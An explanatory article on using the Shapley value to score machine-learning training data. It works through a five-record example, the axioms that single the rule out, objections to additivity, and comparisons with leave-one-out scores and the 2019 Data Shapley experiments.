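# The Shapley value as a rule for valuing training data, compared with rival ranking and pruning methods

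## Scoring training examples by what they add to a model

Data valuation means scoring each record in a training set, such as a patient's medical history or a labelled photograph, by how much it adds to a machine-learning model. People can use the score to decide how much to pay the record's owner, whether to check the record for mistakes, or whether to include it in the next training run. Researchers have proposed many rules for scoring records, and much of the debate in the field is about one of them, the Shapley value.

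The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can earn together and how they might share it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008), and it has long been used in economics and political science. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

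The Shapley value entered data valuation in 2019 through two papers, *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019). *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) credits them with starting this line of work. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, game theorists had already applied the Shapley value to personal data, but they used simple formulas for the data's worth, drawn from network games or recommendation systems. The 2019 papers replaced these formulas with a trained model. Both defended their choice with a theorem that only the Shapley value has a certain short list of properties.

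### From a training set to a utility function

In supervised learning, a computer learns from examples that each pair an input with the right answer. Ghorbani and Zou imagine 1,000 patients who each provide a medical history and say whether they had heart disease. These 1,000 records are the training set. A learning algorithm takes the training set and returns a model, in this case a small neural network, that predicts heart disease from a medical history. The researchers then test the model on other patients, who form the held-out test set, because a model can do well on its own training records simply by memorising them. Accuracy, the share of test patients for whom the model predicts correctly, is the most common performance measure.

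For the purpose of scoring, all of this machinery shrinks to a single function. Take any subset S of the training records, run the algorithm on S alone, measure the resulting model on the test set, and write the number down. That number is the utility of S:

U(S) = performance(model from S)

The utility function is the U that gives every subset its number in this way. Game theory supplies two more terms. A coalition is any subset of the training records, from a single record up to the whole set, with the records cast as players in a game. (Records make no choices, of course. Their owners do, and that will matter.) The marginal contribution of record i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in utility when i joins:

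U(S with i) − U(S)

If a model trained on data from 400 patients is right 71.0% of the time, and adding a 401st patient raises that to 71.2%, the marginal contribution of that patient to those 400 is 0.002. It could be zero or negative for a different 400.

By convention, the empty coalition has utility zero, and Jia and colleagues assume this throughout. But a model with no training data can still be right by chance, about half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question. Subtracting that starting score makes the assumption true, and U then measures the gain over having no data.

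A player can be a whole dataset instead of a single record. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) treats each owner's entire dataset as one player, as when retailers who each know part of what shoppers browse and buy pool their data to build a better advertising model. Scoring single records is the special case in which every owner holds exactly one. The mathematics is the same, but the number of coalitions grows quickly with the number of players. A set of n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 32 for five players and more than 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 patients, and each coalition requires its own training run. Nobody computes the full utility function of a real training set, so researchers estimate scores from a sample of coalitions or with mathematical shortcuts. The properties they prove apply to the exact scores, not necessarily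 to the estimates.

### Why a record has no value by itself

Ghorbani and Zou warn that their scores do not give data a universal value. A record's score depends on the other training records, the learning algorithm and the performance measure, so the same record can be valuable in one setting and worthless in another.

A record's value depends most obviously on the other records in the training set. A second copy of a photograph adds little to a model that has already learned from the first. Likewise, once a model predicts correctly in one region of the data, a new record from that region is worth less than one from a region the model still gets wrong (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*). Ghorbani and Zou found a less obvious case when they scored 22 British health centres as suppliers of patient records for predicting cancer. The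 Nottingham centre's score for colon cancer was clearly negative, meaning that its patients tended to make the model worse. They thought age was the likely reason. Age was the strongest single predictor of colon cancer across all the centres, but the Nottingham patients who went on to a diagnosis were not significantly older than those who did not. The Nottingham records may all have been accurate, but as a group they did not fit the pattern in the other centres' data.

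A record's value also depends on the learning algorithm, so a record that matters a great deal to a logistic regression may matter little to a neural network. *SecDVA* (2026), a framework for secure data markets, includes the network's starting parameters in its definition of data value. A utility function must also assign a number to every coalition of records, including ones nobody would train on. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so an analyst has to choose values for those small coalitions, and more than one choice is reasonable.

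Scores also depend on the chosen performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou point out that the value of a patient's record should change if the task becomes predicting the age at which heart disease begins instead of whether it occurs. Shen, Yang and Liu found in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) that scores can change even when only the test records change.

A statement such as "this record is worth 0.2" is incomplete without the utility function, because two people using different utility functions can get different values for the same record without either making a mistake.

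### What people do with the scores

The same list of numbers serves several purposes, and a rule that does well at one may do badly at another.

One purpose of scoring training examples is to divide money among the people who supplied them. Jia and colleagues were building a system with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients submit part of their medical records to a "data market" and analysts pay to train a model on them. The market then has to divide the analysts' payment among the patients, so both the size of each score and the total matter. If the scores add up to more than the model's utility, the market owes patients more than it collected, and if they add up to less, some of the payment is left over.

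Researchers, including those who developed the method, disagree about whether people should be paid this way. Ghorbani and Zou open with compensation as a motive but end by saying that they do not propose paying people exactly their value. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, go further, calling the common scores unsuitable as a basis for fair pay. Owners must hand over their data before they learn its price, and the buyer controls the design choices that set the price. The scores can also be low for unusual people. In a dataset of climate-model runs, 91.3% of which succeeded, two approximations of the Shapley value gave lower scores to the rare failures than to the successes. Even if a low score correctly measures a rare record's effect on accuracy, it may be a poor reason to pay the owner less.

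Finding bad records, such as those with wrong labels or sensor noise, is a separate task. Ghorbani and Zou test it by flipping labels on purpose, for instance on 600 of 3,000 records in a spam-filtering dataset, and then inspecting records from the lowest score upwards. A scoring rule does better the sooner the flipped labels turn up. The scores do not have to add up to a particular total, and the order among the good records is irrelevant, provided the bad ones are at the bottom. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) stresses that checking takes an expert's time. A rule that flags many sound records therefore wastes that time, even if it also catches all the bad ones. The paper also distinguishes detecting every wrong label from detecting those that change the model's predictions, and recommends different utility functions for the two aims.

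Another task is choosing a subset of the data to train on. Tian and colleagues list the usual reasons for doing this: a limited budget for buying data, limited storage, or a pool that contains harmful records. The goal is to find the subset of a given size with the highest utility. Trying every subset is infeasible, since there are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to pick 100 records out of 1,000. The usual shortcut is to score every record once and keep the highest-scoring ones. But utility depends on the whole subset, and individual scores don't show when two of the top records duplicate each other.

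Diehl and Wilson examine scores in much the same ways when they ask how the choice of utility function can favour some people's data. They look at a group's total score, because pay depends on it, at a record's rank, and at how many of a group's records survive a filter that deletes the lowest-scoring part of the dataset. A different utility function can change one of these measures without changing another.

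### Five records

A small example makes the differences between rules visible, and every rule in the sections that follow will score the same five records. Three of them, A1, A2 and A3, are identical copies. The other two are B and D. The utility function has three parts:

- A coalition gets 0.6 if it contains at least one of A1, A2 and A3. Further copies add nothing.
- It gets another 0.3 if it contains B.
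- D adds nothing to any coalition.

One way to picture it is a test of ten questions. Any copy of A lets the model answer six of them, B lets it answer three others, and no record helps with the tenth. A model without training data answers none, so the empty coalition scores zero. The whole utility function, all 32 coalitions of it, fits in a small table:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of A | 0 | 0.3 |
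| One or more copies of A | 0.6 | 0.9 |

D has no row because its presence never changes the number. The full training set is worth 0.9.

Each record has 16 marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join. B adds 0.3 to every coalition, and D adds 0. A1, A2 and A3 each add 0.6 to the four coalitions that contain neither of the other two, and 0 to the other twelve. No record lowers the utility of any coalition, so the example contains useless and redundant data but no harmful data.

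To see what a good score should do here, suppose first that the records belong to five people and that an analyst has paid $900 for the model, or $100 for each question it answers. The owner of B has a strong claim to $300, since B adds the same amount whichever other records are used. The owner of D has no claim that the others need accept. The remaining $600 is harder to divide. Each owner of a copy can truthfully say that her record alone would have earned all of it, and the analyst can truthfully reply that the model would be just as good without that record. Paying all three owners what they claim, along with B's owner, would cost $2,100. Accepting the analyst's reply in all three cases pays out only $300 and leaves $600 unassigned. An equal split of $200 each looks natural for identical records, but it still needs a justification, and it is harder to defend if two of the copies come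 from the same person.

An inspector looking for worthless records needs a rule that ranks D last and scores the copies clearly higher. If a rule gives A1, A2 and A3 the same low score as D and she deletes all four, the utility falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Deleting any two of the copies would not have lowered it.

A rule that gives each record one score, and identical records the same score, cannot rank these records so that its top choices are right for both a single record and a pair. The best single record is a copy of A, worth 0.6 against B's 0.3. The best pair is one copy of A with B, worth 0.9, whereas two copies of A are still worth only 0.6. To get the single record right, the rule must rank all three copies (A1, A2 and A3) above B, but then its top two records are both copies of A. If it ranks B above the copies, it gets the pair right but chooses B as the single record.

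## The Shapley value and the properties that single it out

Suppose the five records reach the analyst one at a time, and she pays each owner whatever the record adds to the utility when it arrives. Among the copies A1, A2 and A3, the owner of the first to arrive collects $600 and the other two owners get nothing. The Shapley value of a record is its average payment over every possible order of arrival.

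### Two forms of one formula

A set of n records can arrive in n! orders, where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so five records have 120. In any one order, let P be the coalition of records that arrive before record i. The Shapley value of i under the utility function U is

s(i, U) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [U(P with i) − U(P)]

A1 adds 0.6 if it arrives before A2 and A3, and otherwise adds nothing. It arrives first among the three copies in 40 of the 120 orders, so its score is 0.6 × 40/120 = 0.2. A2 and A3 also score 0.2 by the same count. B adds 0.3 in every order and D adds 0, so they score 0.3 and 0. The five scores sum to 0.9, the utility of the full set.

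There is a lot of repetition in this calculation. When A1 arrives just after B, its contribution does not depend on the order in which A2, A3 and D turn up later. It saves work to group together all the orders in which the same coalition S is already present when i arrives. The records in S, |S| of them, can have arrived in |S|! orders, and the records after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. This gives the second form, a weighted sum over coalitions:

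s(i, U) = sum over all S without i of w(S) × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

With five records, the weights are as follows.

| Size of S | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | Weight of all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

A1 adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, {B}, {D} and {B, D}. These coalitions have weights 1/5, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/30, which add up to 1/3, so the weighted sum is again 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

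The last column shows that every coalition size counts equally, which is how *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) describes the rule. This is a strong choice for large training sets, because a record's effect on a model with almost no data counts as much as its effect on a nearly complete one. With 1,000 patients, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/1,000, which is also the combined weight of the more than 10²⁹⁹ coalitions of 500 patients.

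### The properties and the reasons for them

Random arrival makes the formula easy to picture, but it is a weak argument for paying anyone. Real records do not arrive in random order, and one could average the contributions in other ways. The case for the formula therefore rests on its properties, which Jia and colleagues list under three headings:

- Group rationality, which most other authors call efficiency: the scores s(i, U) of all the records add up to the utility of the full set.
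- Fairness, which has two parts. Symmetry: if U(S with i) = U(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then s(i, U) = s(j, U). Null player: if U(S with i) = U(S) for every coalition S without i, then s(i, U) = 0.
- Additivity: s(i, U + V) = s(i, U) + s(i, V), where U + V gives each coalition the sum of its utilities under U and V.

Ghorbani and Zou state the null-player condition correctly, but the formula in the paper by Jia and colleagues has a slip. The text of that paper correctly describes users with zero marginal contributions, while the formula reads U(S with i) = 0. Taken literally, the formula would exclude D, because D and B together have a utility of 0.3. It would also include a record so corrupt that any model trained on it is worthless, even though the Shapley value of such a record is negative, not zero.

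Shapley's 1953 paper lists only three axioms because its version of efficiency already covers null players. If only the records in some group T ever affect the utility, their scores must sum to U(T). Many recent papers replace additivity with linearity, which also requires that multiplying the utility by any constant multiplies the scores by the same constant.

Group rationality matters most when money is involved. Jia and colleagues argue that a rational group would want to share out everything it has earned. The total to be shared depends on which utility is set to zero. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), a paper on a variant of the rule, explains that subtracting U(empty set) from every utility is harmless because it leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. But if a model reaches 90% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, the scores divide 40 percentage points among the data owners,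 not 90.

Group rationality is unnecessary for ranking, because doubling every score in the five-record example violates it without changing the order. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who care only about rankings often regard the property as redundant. Some have dropped it, which leads to the Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley.

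Jia and colleagues justify fairness on the grounds that users' names should not matter, only how the utility responds to their data. Diehl and Wilson find this natural for machine learning, since learning algorithms often assume that the order of the records carries no information. Symmetry applies to two records only if they are interchangeable in every coalition, which is a demanding condition. Tian and colleagues point out that equal scores do not imply that records are interchangeable. Symmetry also compares records, not owners, so an owner who holds two copies of a record gets two shares. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) is one attempt to relax symmetry.

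The null-player property gives zero value to a record that never changes the utility of any coalition. It is the least disputed of the four properties, since few people would pay for such a record. It seldom applies exactly, because a record that flips a single test prediction in a single coalition is no longer a null player, and the property does not determine how much that record should get. Diehl and Wilson add that a null record is still better than one that lowers the utility, so values can be negative.

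The 2019 papers give different reasons for additivity. Jia and colleagues consider data with several uses. If a hospital's records help to predict both heart disease and diabetes, each with its own utility function, the market can settle the two payments separately or together without changing what anyone receives. Ghorbani and Zou argue that because performance is usually a sum over test examples, a record's value for predicting two patients should be its value for the first plus its value for the second.

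The five-record example works this way if each of the ten questions is treated as a separate game worth 0.1. Any one copy of A is enough to answer six of the questions, so the three copies split the 0.1 for each question equally, and each copy's total is 6 × 0.1/3 = 0.2. B gets 0.1 for each of three other questions, or 0.3 in total. The last question adds nothing to any record's value.

Additivity also helps with computation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) scores training data for language models, for which retraining on thousands of subsets is impractical. Training consists of many small updates, each of which adjusts the model using a small batch of examples. The paper treats each update as a separate game, in which a coalition's utility is the change in the model's error if only that part of the batch had been used. By additivity, a record's total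 score is the sum of its scores over all the updates. Using approximate scores for each update, the paper valued the pretraining data for GPT-2, a small language model, with almost no extra computation. About 16% of the text corpora in that data, the Pile, received negative scores, even though the Pile's makers had already filtered it several times.

The sum is the exact score for a different game, in which every update starts from the model that the real training run had reached with all the data. In ordinary Data Shapley, each coalition trains a model from scratch. Additivity does not show that the two games give the same scores.

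### Why only one rule has all four

The proof breaks a complicated utility function into simple ones, called unanimity games, for which the right division of value is clear. For any non-empty group of records T, the unanimity game on T gives a coalition a utility of 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise.

1. Every utility function is a sum of unanimity games, each with its own multiplier. To find the multipliers, start with the smallest groups. The multiplier for a single record is the utility of that record alone. The multiplier for a pair is the pair's utility minus the two single multipliers. For a larger group T, it is U(T) minus the multipliers of all the smaller groups inside T. A coalition collects the prizes of exactly those groups that lie inside it, so the sum reproduces U everywhere.

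2. The properties settle how to divide each unanimity game. Suppose the multiplier is c, which may be positive or negative. A record outside T never changes the utility, so it is a null player and gets 0. Any two members of T are symmetric, because a coalition that lacks both of them still has no complete set after either one joins. They therefore get the same score. The full training set contains T and is worth c, so by efficiency each member gets c/|T|.

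3. Additivity puts the pieces back together. The score of record i must be the sum of c/|T| over all the groups T that contain i. Nothing is left to choose, so at most one rule has the four properties.

4. The Shapley value has them. In any order of arrival each contribution starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the utility of the full set. Swapping two symmetric records in every order swaps their lists of contributions, which gives them the same average. A null player's average is an average of zeros. And a contribution under U + V is the contribution under U plus the contribution under V.

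In the five-record example, each single copy of A has the multiplier 0.6. Two copies together are also worth 0.6, so the multiplier for a pair is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6, which corrects for counting the same six questions twice. For all three copies, it is 0.6 − 1.8 + 1.8 = 0.6. B has 0.3, and every other group has 0. A1's score comes from the four groups that contain it:

| Group | Multiplier | A1's share |
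|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {A1, A2} | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| {A1, A3} | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| {A1, A2, A3} | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The total is 0.6 × (1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.2, the same as the average over orders of arrival.

All four properties are necessary. For each one there is a simple rule that lacks it and has the other three:

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 | B | D | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
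| Give every record zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Pay contributions in one fixed order (A1, A2, A3, B, D) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Split the total equally | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | Null player |
| Split the total equally among records that are not null players | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | Additivity |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | None |

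In their preprint, Ghorbani and Zou omit efficiency from their list of properties but claim that the remaining ones determine the Shapley formula up to a constant. This is wrong because leave-one-out scores also have those properties.

The proof also depends on applying the same rule to many games besides the one at hand. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, mentions that Shapley's axioms single out his rule on the class of monotone games, in which no player ever lowers the utility, but not on the class of strictly monotone games, in which every player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null-player property never applies, and an equal split is efficient, symmetric and additive. If every record in a training set always helped at least a little, paying all the owners the same amount would therefore satisfy all four properties on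 that class of games. It would violate the null-player property only if the same rule also had to handle games that contain useless records.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the properties single out the Shapley value even when they are applied only to the subgames of the game in question and to sums and differences of those subgames. A subgame is the original game with only some of the players able to affect the utility. This is a fairly mild requirement for a training set, because a rule for the five records only has to give sensible answers for variants in which, say, only A1 and B affect the utility.

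### The case against additivity

Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the total value, and the two fairness conditions require like cases to be treated alike. Additivity is harder to describe as a matter of fairness. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call it a desirable technical property with arguably less normative appeal than the others. The rule without additivity in the table above does look wrong, because B adds 0.3 to every coalition and gets only 0.225. But one could fix this by requiring that a record which always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount, a condition that applies to each game separately and doesn't involve sums of games.

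The argument from test sets also has a gap, because some common performance measures are not sums over test examples. One is the F1 score, which people use when the condition to detect is rare. It is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the sick patients the model finds, FP its false alarms and FN the sick patients it misses. Suppose two clinics have one sick patient each, and the model finds both. It raises no false alarms at the first clinic, so F1 is 1, and three at the second, so F1 is 2/5. For the two clinics together F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57, which is neither the sum of the two scores nor their average.

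AUC, which Diehl and Wilson name along with loss and accuracy as a possible measure, is the share of sick-healthy patient pairs in which the model assigns the sick patient the higher risk. Because it is a sum over pairs, a record can have a score for each pair but not for each patient. The Shapley value is still well defined and additive with both F1 and AUC, but Ghorbani and Zou's reason for wanting additivity does not apply to F1 and applies to AUC only with pairs in place of single patients.

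Li and colleagues make a more mathematical objection. A utility function for n records has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and the Shapley value reduces them to n scores. With five records, it reduces 31 numbers to five. Because the rule is linear, a 26-dimensional space of changes to the utility function leaves all five scores unchanged.

Some of these changes affect which records are best to keep. Suppose three different photographs each teach the model to answer two questions that no other record does, so that each adds 0.2 to any coalition, while B still adds 0.3 and D nothing. The Shapley values are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the same as when the three photographs are identical copies. The best single record to keep is now B, whereas with copies it is one of the copies, worth 0.6, and we can't tell from the scores which case we are in.

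Li and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for three or more players. They score a ranking by adding the records in ranked order and summing the utility after each addition, so rankings that put useful records early score higher. They show that the possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that, for any utility function and any group, one can change the utility to put the best ranking in that group without changing any Shapley value.

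They also give a four-player example of what can happen when utility functions are added. Under one utility function the Shapley value ranks the players 4, 3, 2, 1, and under another it ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. No ranking does better in either case. Under the sum of the two functions, players 1 to 4 score 0.25, −3.25, −2.75 and −1.25, so the ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of the 24 possible rankings.

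The example is less alarming than it sounds, because Li and colleagues found it by random search and its utilities jump between −10 and 9 as players join. Accuracy does not usually behave that way as a training set grows. They say that there are many such examples, but not how often anything similar happens with real data. The objection about lost information is harder to dismiss, because it requires only three copies of a photograph. However, it applies to using the scores for ranking. If the aim is to divide $900, it is not obviously a defect that two different games lead to the same payments.

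### Monotonicity in place of additivity

The Shapley value can also be justified without additivity. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) replaces additivity with a condition that concerns players' payments more directly, now usually called strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's payment does not fall. Young showed that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it. The null-player property follows from these three conditions, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately.

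The condition is easy to defend in a data market. If a patient corrects errors in her records and they become more useful in every combination, paying her less would penalize her for the effort.

Strong monotonicity makes a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, so a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same score in both. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A null player in any other game also has marginal contributions of zero, so it gets zero too.

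With this one can recover A1's score of 0.2 without adding any games together. The trick is to move through a chain of games, keeping one record's contributions fixed at each step:

| Game | Utility of a coalition | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.6 if it contains all three copies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X | −0.6 if it contains A1 and A2 but not A3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 if it contains A1 but neither A2 nor A3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
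| Original | 0.6 if it contains any copy, plus 0.3 if it contains B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

B and D are null players in W, X and Y, so they score zero there and the three copies share the full set's value. In W the copies are symmetric and share 0.6, so each gets 0.2. In both W and X, A3 adds 0.6 to a coalition that has A1 and A2 and otherwise adds nothing, so it gets 0.2 in X as well. The full set is worth zero in X and A1 and A2 are symmetric there, so each gets −0.1. A2 makes the same contributions in Y as in X, so it gets −0.1 in Y, and so does A3 by symmetry. The full set is also worth zero in Y, which leaves 0.2 for A1. A1 makes the same contributions in the original game as in Y, so it gets 0.2 there too, and by symmetry so do A2 and A3.

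Pintér uses chains like this one in his proof of Young's theorem. Young's proof in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), an earlier working paper, covers only games in which separate groups are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. The five records are not such a game, since A1 and A2 are worth 0.6 each alone and only 0.6 together. Pintér's proof works on the class of all games, and also on the class of strictly monotone games, where Shapley's original axioms also allow an equal split. An equal split fails Young's test. If B's contribution dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would fall to 0.8 and D's share from 0.18 to 0.16, although D's contributions had not changed.

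By Young's theorem, any efficient and symmetric rule other than the Shapley value violates strong monotonicity, so a critic of additivity who proposes such a rule must defend that violation. The least core, the best-known alternative without additivity, is an example in the version that Li and colleagues discuss. They prove that this version satisfies a property they also call monotonicity, but theirs is much weaker and only requires that a player who never lowers the utility not get a negative score. For some pair of games, then, a record's contributions all hold steady or rise while its score under the least core falls. A critic can accept this, but it is harder to dismiss than the loss of a technical convenience.

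Some people will find strong monotonicity too strong, because it rules out raising one record's value when another becomes less useful, unless the change also affects the first record's own contributions. Basteck and Huettner object to this independence and derive the Shapley value from weaker conditions. They keep efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property, and add two conditions about groups that try to manipulate the game. A group must not gain by lowering its own joint utility while everything else stays the same, or by shifting credit among its members in a way that leaves the contributions of all outsiders unchanged.

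Their example is a company that advertises through search, display and email, with the managers of search and email working together. Emails triggered by search account for 12 units of sales, which the two managers reassign from their joint account to email alone. If the synergies between email and display stay the same, the Shapley value gives the pair no more than before. If the reassignment also reduces display's contribution, the pair gains 2 units. If a condition ruled out that kind of gain too, the equal split would be the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfied it, except when there are exactly two players. The Shapley value protects against some manipulation within a fixed set of players, but not all of it, and neither condition covers an owner who changes the set of players by adding copies.

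### One rule, many games

All of these theorems concern a rule for turning any utility function into scores, not the choice of utility function. On a different test, with four questions that any copy of A could answer and five that B could answer, the copies would get about 0.13 each and B 0.5. Both sets of scores are efficient, symmetric and additive, and both give D nothing. No axiom on the list addresses which test reflects what the records are worth to a hospital or a patient. Diehl and Wilson object to the word "fair" for this reason, arguing that the axioms secure certain kinds of equity within a given game but do little to show whether the valuation as a whole is fair.

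The difficulty arises even when everyone agrees on the test. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a seller who finds that a record is valuable within her own data and sells it at a high price to a buyer with different data. Suppose she owns the five records and sells A1 for $200, in line with its score of 0.2. If the buyer already has a copy of the photograph, A1 has two other correct Shapley values, depending on how he treats his copy. If he counts it as another player alongside her five records, four copies share 0.6 and A1 is worth 0.15. If he takes it as given and asks only what A1 adds to it, A1 is a null player and worth nothing.

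Their remedy is to average a record's Shapley value over many data sets of a fixed size, drawn at random from the same source. The resulting price does not depend on which records the seller owns. The other properties carry over, but efficiency holds only on average, so the scores in any one data set need not add up to its utility. Someone still has to choose the source and the size of the data sets, and in the example above a buyer who already owns the photograph would still overpay.

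## Leave-one-out scores and influence functions

In the five-record example, the analyst told each owner of a copy that the model would be just as good without her record. That reply is a scoring rule, the simplest one in use. The leave-one-out score, or LOO, is the loss in utility when one record leaves the full training set N:

LOO(i, U) = U(N) − U(N without i)

A record's leave-one-out score is the value it adds when it joins the training set after all the others. Scoring n records this way takes n + 1 training runs, so a dataset of 1,000 patients needs 1,001, far fewer than the exact Shapley value requires. Statisticians had the idea long before machine learning researchers did. Cook's distance, from 1977, measures how much a fitted regression changes when one data point is removed.

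| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The three copies each score 0, the same as D, so deleting the lowest-scoring records loses everything the copies contributed. Each score is correct, but adding them up gives the wrong effect for the group. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, states that the library's methods assume removing a group of records has roughly the same effect as all the single removals added together. For the three copies, that sum is 0, but the real effect is 0.6.

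With enough duplicates, selecting records by LOO score can be arbitrarily worse than selecting the best ones. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), using data sets made of groups of interchangeable records, where a coalition earns a group's full worth if it contains any one member. Every group has at least two records, so removing one changes nothing, every LOO score is zero, and picking the top k records by LOO amounts to drawing them at random. For any k of two or more, they construct a case in which the best k records are worth nearly k units, while the random draw is worth at most 3/k units on average. For k = 10, the best records are worth nearly 10 units and the random draw averages at most 0.3.

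### The property that LOO lacks

LOO nevertheless has three of the four properties that single out the Shapley value.

- Symmetry: suppose i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that lacks them both. One such coalition holds all the other records. Adding i to it gives the full set without j, and adding j gives the full set without i, so these two sets have equal utility and the two LOO scores are equal.
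- Null player: a record that never changes any coalition's utility does not change it when the coalition is everybody else.
- Additivity: a difference under U + V is the difference under U plus the difference under V.

Of the Shapley axioms, leave-one-out (LOO) scores violate only efficiency, because their sum can be smaller or larger than the total value of the records. The scores of the five records sum to 0.3, although the records are worth 0.9 together. Two records that are worth 1 together and 0 individually each get a LOO score of 1, so their scores sum to 2, twice their joint value.

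Scaling the scores to add up to the right total would give B's owner the whole $900 in the five-record example. It would be impossible on a test with only the six questions that the copies can answer, because every LOO score would be zero.

### The uniqueness claim of 2019

LOO is therefore the counterexample to the uniqueness claim in the preprint by Ghorbani and Zou. They define LOO there and reject it because it "does not satisfy the equitable valuation conditions", although it has all three of the properties on their list. They go on to state that any rule with these properties must have the form

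s(i, U) = C × sum over all S without i of [U(S with i) − U(S)] / (number of coalitions of size |S| without i)

where C is an arbitrary constant. No choice of C produces LOO. In the five-record example, the formula gives each copy two thirds of B's score for every C other than zero, and LOO gives each copy nothing while B gets 0.3. Adding efficiency to the list excludes LOO and also fixes C, at 1/n. (The preprint's appendix has 1/n!, which is another slip.)

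The error probably entered with the preprint's description of its three conditions as mathematically equivalent to Shapley's. Shapley's efficiency axiom also covers null players, and Ghorbani and Zou kept only the part about null players.

The conference version, *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), did not correct this, and its abstract still claims that the value "uniquely satisfies several natural properties". According to a 2019 blog post about the paper, also titled *Data Shapley*, the three properties are the same and the constant is still arbitrary. Ghorbani's later slides, *Equitable Valuation of Data*, again present the Shapley value as the only one with these three properties. The 2019 paper by Jia, Dao and colleagues includes group rationality in its list, so its theorem is sound.

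The mistake matters because, without efficiency, the axioms give no reason to prefer the Shapley value to LOO for ranking records. Diehl and Wilson note that LOO is a semivalue, and *Beta Shapley* explores other semivalues on the grounds that efficiency is not critical for machine learning. The argument for ranking with the Shapley value instead of LOO therefore has to rest on how well the scores work.

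### The experiments of 2019

Ghorbani and Zou compared the two rules in three tests, including the hunt for flipped labels in a spam filter. The other two tests used 1,000 photographs of flowers, scored with a logistic regression, and 1,000 pictures of T-shirts and shirts, scored with a small convolutional network. Each set of images had 100 wrong labels. In all three tests, inspecting records from the lowest Shapley score upwards uncovered the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. LOO did reasonably well with the logistic regression and about as well as random inspection with the other two models.

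They then used the UK Biobank, a health database covering 500,000 people. For breast cancer and skin cancer separately, they trained a logistic regression on 285 characteristics of 1,000 patients, half of whom were diagnosed within two years of their visit. They measured accuracy on a second group of 1,000 to compute the scores, and on a third, held-out group of 1,000 for the results they reported. The models were right 68.7% of the time for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, compared with 50% for guessing.

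In the removal test, Ghorbani and Zou deleted patients one by one, retraining the model each time. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest Shapley scores and rose when they started with the lowest. Deleting patients in order of LOO score was only slightly better than deleting them at random. In the acquisition test, they trained a separate model to predict a patient's score from the patient's characteristics, then recruited from a pool of 2,000 new patients, starting with the highest predicted scores. Accuracy improved more with Shapley scores than with LOO scores or random recruitment.

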